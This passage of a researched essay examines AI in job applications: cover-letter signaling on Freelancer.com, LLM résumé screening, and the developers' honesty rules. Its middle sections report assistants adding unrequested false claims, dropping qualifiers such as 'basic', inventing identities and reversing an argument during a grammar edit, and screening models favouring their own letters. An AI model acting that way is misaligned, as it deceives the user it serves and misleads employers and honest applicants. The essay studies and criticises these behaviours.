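But the ratings are weaker evidence than they appear. Van Inwegen and her co-authors estimate that they would probably have noticed if the extra hires had been 0.2 standard deviations worse than the others. This seems optimistic, because the extra hires made up only about 7 percent of the people hired in the group with the tool, so a gap of that size would have lowered the group's average by about 0.015 standard deviations. With roughly 3,000 people hired in each group, a difference that small would be indistinguishable from random variation.

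The tool also did much less than a current assistant. In the published version, Wiles (who previously published as van Inwegen), Munyikwa and Horton (2025) describe it as "nongenerative". It corrected people's writing but didn't write anything for them. The trial is therefore good evidence about the step from Joan's plain résumé to a cleaner one, but little evidence about what happens when an assistant writes the whole application.

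### Cover letters before and after ChatGPT

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses data from Freelancer.com, where employers post small one-off tasks and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which attracted 2.7 million applications.

The researchers measured how well a proposal fitted the job by having a language model grade it on nine questions, such as whether the writer understood the goal of the task. Questions about customization counted double, and a proposal almost identical to another by the same person got no credit for customization. They measured effort by the time between opening the advertisement and applying. Before ChatGPT, this averaged only about a minute and a half, so even a signal that takes little effort can be useful if few people bother to send it.

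Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting the price by $26. From late March 2024, it was worth about $15. These figures understate the fall, because scores had become more spread out, so one standard deviation covered more points. The value of each extra point on the 18-point scale fell from about $9 to about $3.

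Proposals used to score higher when people spent more time on them, but among those written with the site's own AI tool, the ones that took less time scored higher. A high score also stopped predicting that the person hired would complete the job successfully.

These results fit the trial of the writing tool. Before ChatGPT, employers valued proposals tailored to the job, but Galdin and Silbert found no clear sign that they valued general qualities such as correct English and a professional tone. A spelling checker improves these general qualities, but the applicant still has to tailor the proposal.

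A comparison over time can't show that AI caused all of this. The average number of applications per job also rose from 29 to 63, and employers with twice as many proposals to read may have read them less carefully. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the market as it was before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if employers could learn nothing from written proposals. In the simulation, workers in the top fifth for ability were hired 19 percent less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often.

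The able workers lose in the simulation partly because they tend to ask for higher pay. When employers can't tell who is better, they have more reason to choose whoever asks for less. Average wages fall by 5 percent, and employers are about as well off as before, since the savings on wages roughly offset the loss from hiring weaker workers. Much as with the faked conscientiousness test, the good applicants who don't get the job suffer most.

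The 19 percent figure describes a hypothetical market in which letters are worthless, but in the actual data they kept part of their value. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, nevertheless cite the figure as an effect of widespread AI use.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies what happened when Freelancer.com introduced its AI writing tool in April 2023. With one click, the tool could write a complete letter from the job advertisement and the worker's profile. Only workers on certain membership plans had access, and employers couldn't see who had used it. The data cover 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs over eight months.

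The researchers measured tailoring by how much the important words in a letter overlapped with those in the advertisement. Using the tool raised this score by 1.31 standard deviations. Access to it also seemed to raise a worker's chance of hearing back from an employer by about 5 percent, from a base of 7.4 percent. But this second result depends on the assumption that workers with and without access would otherwise have followed the same trend, and it no longer holds under modest departures from that assumption.

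The evidence that letters became less informative is much stronger. After the tool arrived, the relationship between tailoring and hearing back weakened by 52 percent, and tailoring no longer predicted who got an offer. The relationship weakened more among employers who had recently hired on the site (51 percent) than among others (28.5 percent), perhaps because those with recent hires knew what letters used to look like.

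It also affected people who didn't use the tool. The relationship fell by 70 percent for letters written with the tool and by 36 percent for the rest. Cui and colleagues take this as a sign that employers had begun to discount tailored letters in general. That is plausible, but some of the other letters may also have come from AI, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before and the researchers couldn't see who was using it outside the site.

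Even before the tool, tailoring had little effect on who was chosen. A letter one standard deviation more tailored raised the chance of being chosen by 0.1 percentage points, from a base of 0.6 percent. Cui and colleagues found no change in how many jobs employers filled, what they paid, or how many jobs were completed after the tool was introduced.

### Can employers still tell who is an expert?

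On Freelancer.com, nobody knows exactly how good each applicant is. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (2026) reports a 2023 experiment in which Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright used writers whose backgrounds they knew. In the hiring half, people who had worked in either data science or management consulting wrote pitches for jobs in both fields, first without help and then with the chance to improve them using ChatGPT. The other half did the same with entrepreneurs pitching business ideas. Evaluators with experience in the field, who knew whether ChatGPT had been available, then estimated how likely each writer was to be an expert. In total, 801 evaluators judged pitches by 343 writers.

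Cowgill and colleagues argue that AI doesn't have to make this harder. In a simplified version of their model, the quality of a pitch is

effort + expertise + boost from AI + luck.

Whether AI makes experts harder to spot depends on who gets the larger boost. Suppose an expert's unaided pitch rates 8 and a novice's rates 4. If AI adds 1 point to the expert's and 4 to the novice's, the pitches rate 9 and 8, and a little luck could put the novice ahead. If it adds 3 points to the expert's and nothing to the novice's, they rate 11 and 4, and the expert is easier to spot than before.

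In the experiment, ChatGPT helped novices slightly more than experts on average. Pitches became a little better and more alike, and screening errors rose by 4 to 9 percent, depending on the measure. Evaluators gave the average writer a 45 percent chance of being an expert, with or without ChatGPT.

"Errors" here mostly means doubt. When ChatGPT was available, evaluators were confidently right 19 percent of the time instead of 22 percent, but also confidently wrong slightly less often (16 percent instead of 17). The average squared error, the most direct measure of accuracy, barely changed. Evaluators seemed to realize they had less to go on, since they were willing to pay about 6 percent more for extra information, such as a background check on an applicant.

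This experiment doesn't separate the effect of losing the signal from the effect of faking. Cowgill and colleagues told writers to come across as experts whether or not they were, so some of the novices may have made things up, and ChatGPT may have helped them do it. Writers also always produced the ChatGPT version second, so some of the improvement may come from writing a second draft.

### Personality tests and recorded interviews

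An assistant can also answer a questionnaire. In the earlier example of 1,000 people applying for 100 jobs, the 400 who faked the conscientiousness test still had to be fairly conscientious to get hired, because their scores depended partly on their honest answers. Suppose each of them instead gives the questions and the job advertisement to an assistant, which returns the ideal answers.

All 400 now get the top score, whatever they are like. The employer has to pick almost at random among them, so the people it hires are only average in conscientiousness. With human faking, the people hired performed 0.39 standard deviations better than the average applicant, but here the test gives the employer no advantage. An honest applicant has almost no chance of a job. This case is extreme, because assistants may not give perfect answers and some people will change them, but it shows why faking with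 AI could do more damage than faking by hand.

A forced-choice test may not help much, because an assistant that has read the job advertisement can guess which of two attractive statements the employer would prefer.

Some employers use recorded video interviews, in which applicants answer set questions on camera with no interviewer present. An applicant could read out answers that an AI assistant wrote. The recording would show how convincingly she delivers them, but not necessarily whether she could have come up with them herself. A live interviewer can check this by asking about the details.

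### When AI reads the application

Employers also use AI to sort applications, and it doesn't always choose the better candidate. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen et al., 2026) tested nine models on pairs of résumés created for real job advertisements. In each pair, one candidate had every relevant qualification the other had and at least one more. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate in 96 percent of pairs, but the nine models often scored below 95 percent. They also struggled to recognize when two candidates were equally qualified. Larger and newer models generally did better, and companies have since released more capable ones, so these figures probably understate what the best current models can do.

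Better screening of this kind won't stop faking, because the stronger résumé in each pair is the one that lists more qualifications. A model that reliably gives a higher score for an extra certificate will also do so for an invented one, unless somebody checks.

Pagan and colleagues studied what happens when AI both writes and reads the letters. They took 50 real CVs for each of ten jobs and had eleven models write a letter for every candidate. Nine were commercial models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and these also scored the applications from 1 to 10. The other two, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, were small enough to run on a laptop.

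The evaluators clearly preferred some models' letters over others. When they saw only the letters, those by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above the average for the same candidate, and those by Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.53 points below. The differences shrank considerably when the evaluators also saw the CV, and the top model's letters then scored only 0.12 points above average.

Even so, the choice of model could change who got through. In the worst combination, the 25 stronger candidates for a job used Llama-3.1-8B and the 25 weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. About 1.8 of the stronger candidates lost their places as a result, and about two more would have lost theirs even if everyone had used the same model, because the scores are noisy. "Stronger" means that the evaluator itself had ranked them higher based on the CV alone, so the study doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of who deserved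 the job, but it also doesn't show that a human recruiter would have agreed with that ranking.

Some models also favored their own letters. With the CV included, DeepSeek V4 Flash rated its own letters 0.22 points above average, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially no preference for its own. Pagan and colleagues also cite Xu and colleagues, who found that models preferred résumés they had written to human-written ones 67 to 82 percent of the time. If that holds in real hiring, applicants who write their own résumés would be at the greatest disadvantage.

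Most of these preferences came from ordinary features of the writing. The evaluators gave letters the most credit for closely matching the job advertisement, and then for being easy to read. Human employers on Freelancer.com had begun to discount close matches within a month of the site giving workers its AI writing tool. An employer that uses a model for the first round of screening may therefore go back to rewarding close matches, which experienced human readers have learned to discount.

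Pagan and colleagues worry that this disadvantages poorer applicants, because people who can't pay for a good model have to run a small one on their own computer. They probably overstate the problem, since several companies offer free versions of their chatbots, and someone without a subscription is more likely to use one of those. The exact ranking of models will also change soon, because companies replace them often. But an applicant can't know which model will read her letter, and she will never find out if it rejects her because of her assistant's style.

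### Who gains and who loses

People who used to write generic letters gain the most from an AI assistant, at least at first. On Freelancer.com, access to the tool improved letters about half as much as usual for workers who were one standard deviation above average at tailoring them. Workers who tailored well used to stand out because of their letters, and now they stand out less, whether or not they use AI themselves.

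Writers who gain from an assistant may not keep their advantage. Lena looks as capable as Joan if she is the only one with an assistant, but when everyone has one, employers rely less on letters and she is back to competing on her price and record. Spending time on the draft may still help. Most people on Freelancer.com sent the tool's letters with little or no editing. When the same person spent one standard deviation longer on a draft, their chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, about two-thirds of the average rate for letters written with the tool. But people may edit more carefully when they apply for jobs that suit them, so the editing may not have caused all of the difference.

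Newcomers may be at a disadvantage even if they write well. After the tool arrived, the relationship between a worker's reputation on the site and hearing back from an employer became 22 percent stronger, and someone who has never had a job there has no reputation. Reputation also may not be a good substitute for letters. Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything employers could see about a worker's background, including reputation, explained only about 3 percent of the differences in ability.

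People writing in a second language have more to gain from help than most. In the 2021 trial, more than 80 percent of the job seekers were in countries where English isn't the main native language, and the tool improved their spelling more than it did for job seekers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Their chance of being hired rose from about 2.6 to 2.9 percent, compared with about 5.1 to 5.5 percent in the four English-speaking countries, so the gap between the groups hardly changed. Country is only a rough guide to language, though, since many people in the first group write excellent English.

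Cowgill and colleagues found that AI can make good applicants from non-English-speaking countries easier to recognize. On one measure, ChatGPT raised evaluators' errors by about 19 percent for writers from English-speaking countries and lowered them by about 16 percent for writers from other countries. They think this is because experts know the vocabulary of their field even if their English is otherwise weak, so they can tell ChatGPT what to say and notice its mistakes, while novices with weak English can do neither. The evidence is still thin, because a second measure, how uncertain the evaluators were, didn't show a clear difference between the two groups.

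Whether the help is fair to the employer depends on the job. If a database analyst writes careful queries but clumsy English, correcting her letter helps the employer judge her on the skills the job requires. If the job is answering customers' emails in English without an AI assistant, the same corrections hide a weakness the employer needs to know about. A short supervised writing test would then be fairer to everyone than the letter.

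## Do assistants add false claims that nobody asked for?

Joan can ask an assistant only to improve the writing in her résumé and get back one that claims things she never did. This is unrequested fabrication, where the assistant adds a false or unsupported claim that nobody asked for. Tests from 2026 suggest that it happens often when people ask for a résumé tailored to a particular job, but they provide less evidence about how serious the additions are.

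### An experiment with known facts

*Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (Takano, 2026) reports the most detailed test. It used ten synthetic résumés, each with a list of every true claim about the imaginary applicant and a second list of things an assistant might falsely add, such as certifications, tools and language skills. Each résumé came with two job advertisements, both requiring something the applicant lacked. The applicant met about 75 percent of the requirements in one and about 45 percent in the other.

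Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote each résumé for each job three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 180 rewrites. The first condition used an ordinary prompt that neither encouraged nor forbade additions. The second used a prompt with strict factual rules, such as not adding unsupported claims or upgrading modest ones. The third used an ordinary prompt, but a human reviewer corrected each rewrite using the list of true claims. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a model from a different company, then compared the rewrites with the originals and counted the problems.

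| Condition | Rewrites with at least one problem | Problems per rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 96.7% | 6.80 |
| Strict factual instructions | 50.0% | 0.92 |
| Human check: before | 96.7% | 6.88 |
| Human check: after | 75.0% | 2.82 |
| Newer model (Claude Fable 5), ordinary prompt | 90.0% | 4.65 |

As in the surveys of applicants, the "at least one" measure counts a résumé with one inflated phrase the same as one with an invented certificate. The average number of problems per faulty rewrite is more informative. Half of the rewrites under strict instructions had a problem, but those averaged fewer than two each, compared with about seven in the faulty rewrites from the ordinary prompt.

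The newer model produced only 20 rewrites, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 70 to 97 percent. Takano concludes that progress in models has not solved the problem. That seems right, but Claude Fable 5 did better on some of the worst errors. It never invented an identity, and it falsely claimed that applicants met the requirement they lacked in only 2 of 19 cases (11 percent), compared with 47 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The experiment didn't test Fable 5 with strict instructions, which might have reduced its errors further.

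### Five kinds of problem

The next table shows the five kinds of problem, with examples of how each might appear on Joan's résumé. The counts are from the 60 rewrites that the human reviewer checked.

| Kind | Example | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented identity | A made-up name and email address at the top | 6 | 0 |
| Listed absent item | The certificate she never finished | 47 | 14 |
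| Dropped qualifier | "SQL (basic queries)" becomes "SQL" | 22 | 10 |
| Altered claim | Her three-person project becomes a "company-wide program" | 94 | 34 |
| New claim | "Presented monthly findings to senior management" | 244 | 111 |

Invented identities probably matter least in practice, though they sound the most alarming. The synthetic résumés had no names or contact details, and the model sometimes made them up. A real résumé already has a name on it, and most people would notice a stranger's name on their own résumé.

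Dropped qualifiers and many altered claims are forms of embellishment. Altered claims were more common when an applicant had worked in two very different fields. The experiment included four such résumés. In 12 rewrites of each résumé, the model changed the person's role or the scope of their work 12 times for a designer who also built websites, but 36 times for a German lawyer who also worked in localization (adapting products for other countries). It presented some of the lawyer's legal experience as leading localization programs. These results may reflect the particular résumés, since there was only one for each pair of fields, but they are a plausible warning for people changing careers.

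Adding new claims and listing absent items are closer to invention. New claims were the most common problem under the ordinary prompt. The strict instructions explicitly forbade them, but they still made up 40 of the 55 problems that remained. The same instructions eliminated dropped qualifiers and invented identities.

### Why the false versions fit the job better

Gemini also rated how well each rewrite matched the job on a scale from 1 to 5, without considering whether the rewrite's claims were true. Rewrites from the ordinary prompt averaged 4.88, compared with 4.55 under strict instructions and 4.75 after the human check. Invented qualifications counted as matches, so they account for part of the ordinary prompt's lead.

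A model can falsely claim qualifications that an applicant lacks, as people do when they fake, without having a person's motives. If someone asks it to tailor a résumé to a job and the résumé has nothing relevant to move to the top, a false claim is one of the few ways left to improve the fit. The missing requirements that the model most often claimed applicants met were close to their real experience, as when it recast marketing work as employer-branding strategy.

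To see what this could do to an employer, suppose 100 people apply for a job that requires a certification, and only 20 have it. If the other 80 all use an assistant that supplies the missing requirement 47 percent of the time, and nobody checks, then

80 × 0.47 ≈ 38

of them will appear to have it. The employer sees 58 qualified applicants, and about two-thirds of them aren't qualified. At the 5 percent rate under strict instructions, only 4 unqualified people would appear among 24. The real rate for certifications may be different, since the missing requirements in the experiment also included tools, languages and experience in particular fields.

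An employer that screens with AI may reward these additions, since the models in Pagan and colleagues' study favored letters that closely matched the job advertisement. When the models were also given the CV, similarity to the CV mattered just as much. A letter that doesn't match the CV might therefore be favored somewhat less, unless the assistant has added the same false claim to both.

A résumé can also match a job better by including more true information. Abhinav (2026), in *Career-Aware Resume Tailoring via Multi-Source Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Provenance Tracking*, describes a tool that searches a person's old résumés for relevant experience and keeps newly generated text out of the entries about past employers. For six jobs in fields where the candidate had worked before, the search raised the tool's own score for fit by an average of 7.8 points. The largest gain, 23 points,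 came from data work that an old résumé mentioned and the current one left out. For two jobs in unfamiliar scientific fields, the score fell by 8 points. The test covered only one person's career and didn't measure accuracy, so it doesn't show that the tool is reliable. It does show that a current résumé can omit experience that would help the applicant, and that honest rewriting can't always make up for experience the applicant lacks.

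### What a human check misses

Takano reviewed the rewrites in the experiment using the list of true claims and a fixed order of checks, and limited each session to about two and a half hours. Even so, 44 of the 58 faulty rewrites still had at least one problem after the review, including one that mistakenly went through unedited. The review also introduced a problem into a rewrite that had none.

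It worked best on claims that someone was specifically looking for. The last step was to compare the résumé with the job's requirements, and the share of rewrites that falsely claimed the missing qualification fell from 47 to 2 percent. All six invented identities disappeared too. Takano calls these results "near-categorical guarantees", which is too strong for six identities and one reviewer. A reviewer who missed one in five invented identities would still have about a 26 percent chance of catching all six.

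Nearly half of the dropped qualifiers and new claims survived the human check, because a missing word leaves nothing on the page that looks wrong and a plausible new sentence reads like the true ones around it. The strict instructions left fewer of these errors and fewer problems overall. The experiment didn't combine the instructions with a human check, though the two seem to catch different things.

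Joan might do better than this reviewer, because she knows her own career and has one résumé to check instead of 60. But she has no list of true claims, and she may not remember exactly what she did four years ago. She also benefits from most of the errors, so she has less reason to look for them.

People may edit differently when their mistakes could hurt them. A doctor who claims too much certainty could face a lawsuit, while Joan may get an interview by leaving out "basic". *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts of medical notes with the versions that clinicians signed. In the passages clinicians rewrote, 4,803 sections gained expressions of uncertainty such as "likely" where there had been none, and 3,135 lost all of theirs. Clinicians may simply write more cautiously than they talk to patients,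 so this doesn't prove that the AI had removed anything.

People may also feel that they have made a draft their own when much of it is still the AI's. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) had 81 people edit AI drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows and apology letters, to match their own style. Participants often felt that the edited texts sounded like them, but by a computer measure of style, the texts were closer to AI writing than to what the same people wrote unaided. The study was about style, so it doesn't show how many factual errors people would catch. Some applicants may not edit at all. In a survey of 2,000 American adults by the résumé company Novoresume, 27.1 percent of workers said they had submitted a fully AI-generated résumé without editing it (Kurtuy, 2026). Only 7.5 percent said they had let AI write most or all of their résumé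 the last time they updated it, so many of the 27.1 percent may have done this just once, or have understood "fully AI-generated" loosely.

### Do other tests agree?

Takano's numbers need independent support, because the same person designed the experiment, reviewed the résumés and checked the AI judge, Gemini. The check of Gemini covered only 20 rewrites. Takano decided whether each contained any problem, without seeing Gemini's answers, and agreed with Gemini on 17. After reviewing the three disputed rewrites again, Takano judged Gemini right on 18 of the 20. All three disputes were about whether borderline wording counted as embellishment, and careful readers could easily disagree about that.

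Two of the disputes were among the five rewrites checked in the strict-instructions group, so the 50 percent figure is less certain than the 96.7 percent. The check also tested only whether a rewrite had any problems, not whether Gemini had counted them correctly, so the average of 6.80 could be well off even if nearly every rewrite did contain something false.

The closest independent test is Indukuri and Agrawal (2026), *Grounded Optimization*, which used fixed rules instead of an AI judge. The rules flagged errors such as a cloud computing service that the résumé's original job description didn't mention, or a technology that didn't exist yet when the person held the job. Three older or small models rewrote 25 synthetic résumés and, without safeguards, averaged between 2.48 and 5.36 errors per résumé. Many résumés had no errors and a few had a lot. In one example, all three models added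 cloud experience for a software intern who had none and had spent three months writing and testing Python code. In another, a search technology that Indukuri and Agrawal date to 2022 was added to a bank analyst's job that ended in 2019.

The researchers wrote the job advertisements to provoke such errors, so ordinary users might see fewer. With strict instructions, one of the models made no errors that the rules could detect. This result is hard to compare with the 50 percent in the other experiment, because the rules would miss a claim like "presented monthly findings to senior management". New claims of that sort were the main problem that strict instructions failed to prevent.

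Models can stay close to a résumé when they only have to summarize it. In *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026), four older models wrote nearly a million short summaries of synthetic résumés for employers. The prompt told them to take facts only from the résumé, and an automated checker found that the factual sentences were largely accurate, though less so toward the end of each summary. Together with the rewriting experiments, this suggests that asking for a better fit causes many of the false claims. The evidence is only suggestive because the studies differ in other ways too.

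Models do much worse when they have few facts to work with. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (Renze, 2026) examined 366 first-person entries about Renze's life, which models had written from a template, two sample entries and a quotation for each day. An AI auditor checked the entries against her memoirs and other records, and could not verify the central scene in 354 of them. Most of these placed real people or places in scenes the records didn't support. Only 19 entries contradicted the records, and some of the others may describe real events that nobody wrote down. In a later test, giving a model extracts from the records reduced the failure rate, but only to 83.3 percent.

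This is one person's book, and most applicants give an assistant more to work with. But Joan could easily create the same situation if she asked for an interview answer about resolving a conflict and didn't describe one. The assistant can ask her for an example or leave a blank, but it can also make one up, and she may not realize that she has invited that.

### When the applicant doesn't know

An honest rival can lose the job to a false résumé even if Joan sent it without noticing the errors. Unlike in ordinary faking, the assistant has misled Joan before anyone else. She asked for better wording, so she can reasonably assume that the facts are still her own. Whether or not an assistant can intend to deceive her, she ends up with a false belief about her own résumé.

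A friend who secretly added a certificate to Joan's résumé would wrong her even if it got her the job. She might have refused, and she is the one who could be dismissed if the employer found out. An assistant that adds a false claim she didn't ask for also takes away her chance to refuse. If the application form asks her to confirm that everything is correct, her confirmation will be false.

Joan still has some responsibility to read what she sends. If she notices the certificate and leaves it in, she is faking too. If she doesn't read the résumé, she is careless, which becomes harder to excuse as more people learn that assistants add false claims. Under England's Fraud Act, not having checked is a weaker defense for someone who knew the résumé might be untrue, though carelessness alone probably doesn't count as dishonesty.

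Some people also can't easily check an assistant's draft for false claims. An applicant writing in a second language may not notice that the assistant has changed "familiar with" to "proficient", which claims more. She has good reasons to use an assistant, but she relies on it to preserve distinctions like this one.

### How "basic" disappears

Joan's résumé says "SQL (basic queries)", and she asks an assistant to tailor it to a job ad for an analyst with strong SQL skills. The new version just says "SQL". She knows some SQL, so she sees nothing false in the line. But an employer who asked for strong SQL skills will probably assume she has them.

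Even a request to correct grammar can have this effect. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave models 86 student essays about self-driving cars under different instructions, including one to correct only the grammar. One student had written that the benefits didn't outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku removed "perhaps" and reversed the comparison, so that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits. The models had also received an expert's comments on each essay, which may explain some of the changes, but someone who asks for a grammar check doesn't expect a different argument.

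Next, Joan starts a new conversation, pastes in the tailored résumé and asks for a cover letter. The word "basic" is no longer in the résumé, so the assistant can't preserve it. The assistant copies "strong SQL skills" from the advertisement into her letter, and what was only a missing qualifier in the résumé becomes a false statement.

Joan then uses the same résumé to practice for the interview. The assistant suggests that the interviewer might ask about a time she sped up a complicated query. She has never done this, so she asks for a sample answer and gets a convincing story about a slow sales report. If she memorizes it and tells it as her own, she is now knowingly inventing experience. Takano warns that an error in a résumé can become the basis for interview questions in this way, although the published results cover only the résumés.

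If Joan tells the truth instead, the interviewer learns that she can write only basic queries and has reason to doubt her letter, which says "strong SQL skills". Interviews can expose many mismatches like this. In *Better Together* (2025), 21.6 percent of applicants had listed at least one required skill on their résumé that an AI interview then rated "Not Familiar". That figure doesn't show whether the applicants or their assistants had added the skills, and Joan's interviewer can't tell who changed her letter either. Joan can explain that an assistant removed the word "basic", but an applicant who had removed it herself could say the same thing.

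## Whose honesty is at stake when an assistant writes in the user's name?

When an assistant drops the word "basic" without being asked, it misleads Joan before she misleads anyone else. Responsibility is harder to assign when she asks for the false claim. Suppose her title at her last job was "Data Assistant", and she tells the assistant to change it to "Data Manager". If she sends the résumé, she has lied. The assistant signed nothing and gains nothing, but it wrote the false title after she had told it the true one. The companies that build assistants have published rules that apply to this case, but they don't all lead to the same answer.

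### The rules that developers publish

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic also uses it to train them. It sets a higher standard of honesty for Claude than most people expect from each other. Claude shouldn't tell even white lies, such as claiming to love a disappointing gift, or give users a false impression through selective emphasis or technically true statements.

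These norms apply to sincere assertions, which are first-person statements put forward as true, but not to performative assertions, which both parties know don't express the speaker's own view. If a user asks for a one-sided persuasive essay, Claude can write it without lying, because neither of them takes the essay for Claude's opinion.

Askell and colleagues also limit the honesty principles to Claude's own assertions. They treat helping a user deceive someone else as a question of harm. For example, Claude may compile a research report on manipulation tactics but shouldn't help someone manipulate another person into self-harm.

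In their discussion of harm, however, Askell and colleagues say that Anthropic doesn't want Claude to produce deceptive "artifacts", such as essays or summaries, or to help people who are trying to deceive. A résumé with a false job title seems to be a deceptive artifact, even though the lie in it is Joan's. But they don't define the term, and they ask Claude to weigh costs and benefits, so this isn't a flat ban.

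OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is the equivalent document for the models behind ChatGPT. Under the October 2025 version, the assistant should not, by default, mislead users, third parties, or the developers who build products on the model. An employer is a third party, so the default covers Joan's résumé. Users can override it with an explicit instruction, but not with a hint.

The default is weaker for omissions. OpenAI describes lying by omission as withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. If Joan asks for a résumé that leaves out the job she was dismissed from, she already knows about the dismissal, so the omission affects only the employer's understanding.

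In one of OpenAI's examples, a user writing satire asks for made-up government statistics. The assistant supplies them, which OpenAI doesn't count as lying because the user has no reasonable expectation of truth. In another, a developer doesn't want customers to learn which model its chatbot runs on, so the chatbot tells them it isn't sure. OpenAI says the model should comply with such requests "without trying to police the truth", but that using its output to mislead others may violate the company's usage policies. Those policies bind the people who use the model. OpenAI therefore relies partly on these rules to prevent deception, and it can enforce them by acting against customers' accounts.

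OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) justifies requiring an explicit instruction on the grounds that truthfulness should be predictable and shouldn't drift with the mood of a conversation, and that an explicit instruction keeps any change "transparent and legible". The change is transparent to Joan, who knows that the title is false because she asked for it, but not to the employer she is deceiving, who never sees her instruction.

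OpenAI has since revised the Spec. An August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. A larger revision followed on October 29. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says this revision is meant to help models use good judgment where their instructions don't settle the matter. It is organized around five values, including honesty, minimizing harm and "care". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care includes considering the circumstances of those affected and following professional norms. That could give the interests of an employer or an honest rival more weight than before.

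The revision probably doesn't change the answer in Joan's case, though. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. OpenAI had placed the rule against lying at a particular level in 2025, and users can still explicitly override rules at that level.

Few developers have published rules this detailed. Microsoft released its own in September 2026, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). When Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues audited models from six developers for *SpecEval* (2025), they found only three documents that they considered behavioral specifications. Google's was a list of 23 statements from 2022 for a system called Sparrow.

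A company's models may also fail to follow its published rules. Ahmed and colleagues wrote 20 test prompts for each statement in the three documents. They had a model from each company answer the prompts for that company's document, then judge whether its own answers followed the rules. The answers complied 82 percent of the time for Anthropic, 76 percent for OpenAI and 64 percent for Google. Some of the failures came from overly literal judging. Models lost points for explaining how to perform CPR because the rule on emergencies called for only generic advice. The companies have since replaced all of these models, but OpenAI acknowledged in October 2026 that its current ones "do not yet fully reflect" its Spec.

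### One job title under two sets of rules

The same false title can get onto Joan's résumé in several ways, and the rules treat them differently.

| What happens | Anthropic's constitution (January 2026) | OpenAI's Model Spec (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Joan asks only for better wording, and the assistant changes the title without telling her | Breaks the honesty principles, because Joan now has a false belief about her own résumé | Breaks the default against misleading users and third parties |
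| Joan writes, "I was a Data Assistant, but put Data Manager" | Not a lie by Claude, but probably a deceptive artifact, so the answer depends on the harm | Her explicit instruction can override the default, unless a stricter rule applies, but she may be violating the usage policies |
| Joan gives her title as "Data Manager", and nothing in the conversation contradicts her | No breach by Claude, which is less responsible for harm if someone has deceived it | No breach, because the assistant isn't intentionally saying anything untrue |

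The two companies agree about the unrequested change. Anthropic generally holds Claude to a higher standard when it does something nobody asked for. Askell and colleagues compare a financial advisor who moves a client's money into bad investments on his own initiative with one who does so on the client's instructions. Both may have acted wrongly, but the first is more to blame.

The main disagreement is about the explicit request. Such a request overrides OpenAI's default unless a stricter rule prevents it. Some of the stricter rules concern breaking the law, so an invented medical license would be a different matter from an inflated office title. Claude has to weigh several factors, most of which make the false title look minor. The title may not change who gets the job, and Joan could type the two words herself and will be the one to send them. But consent to the harm also matters, and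 neither the employer nor the other applicants have given it. Two careful readers of the constitution could easily reach different conclusions.

Joan could also ask the assistant to "make my title sound more senior". She hasn't explicitly asked for anything false, so OpenAI's default should still apply. The assistant could describe her work to show how much responsibility she had, but it shouldn't give her a more senior title than she held. Anthropic's guidance that Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally supports the same approach.

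### If only the user is responsible

The simplest position is that the applicant alone is responsible for whether a résumé is honest. Joan knows what her job was, decides what to send, and signs the form.

This fits how we usually think about ghostwriting. In *Footing* (1979), the sociologist Erving Goffman distinguished three roles that one speaker often combines. The animator utters the words, the author chooses them, and the principal is the person whose position they express. When a president reads a speechwriter's speech aloud, the speechwriter is the author, but the president is the principal and has to answer for its promises. Joan is likewise the principal of her résumé, whoever drafts it.

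The strongest argument for this position is that the assistant can't check the facts. It can't call Joan's old employer, and job titles are a poor guide to what people did. Someone whose company called her a "Data Ninja" can reasonably write "Data Analyst". Someone whose old résumé says "assistant" may have been promoted since. An assistant that tried to enforce accuracy would accuse a lot of honest people.

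There is also an argument from autonomy. OpenAI doesn't want its models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, because the company would then be judging morality for everyone who uses them. In one of its examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first asking the user to justify the business ethically.

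American lawyers have had a similar debate about ghostwritten court papers. In a 2007 opinion, the American Bar Association's ethics committee said that lawyers may help people who represent themselves write court papers without disclosing that help to the court. The committee saw nothing dishonest in this because the lawyer makes no statement to the court. Some federal courts have disagreed, partly because judges read papers more leniently when they think a non-lawyer wrote them. On that view, hidden help misleads a reader who relies on knowing who wrote the text, such as an employer who treats a cover letter as a writing sample.

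But the author may still be partly responsible for false content. Suppose a president asks for a better unemployment number, and his speechwriter puts 3 percent in the speech, knowing that the real rate is 5 percent. The speechwriter hasn't lied to the public, since the public never heard from him, but he has helped the president lie, and most people would think less of him for it. So even if Joan is the only one asserting anything, we can still ask whether the assistant should help her.

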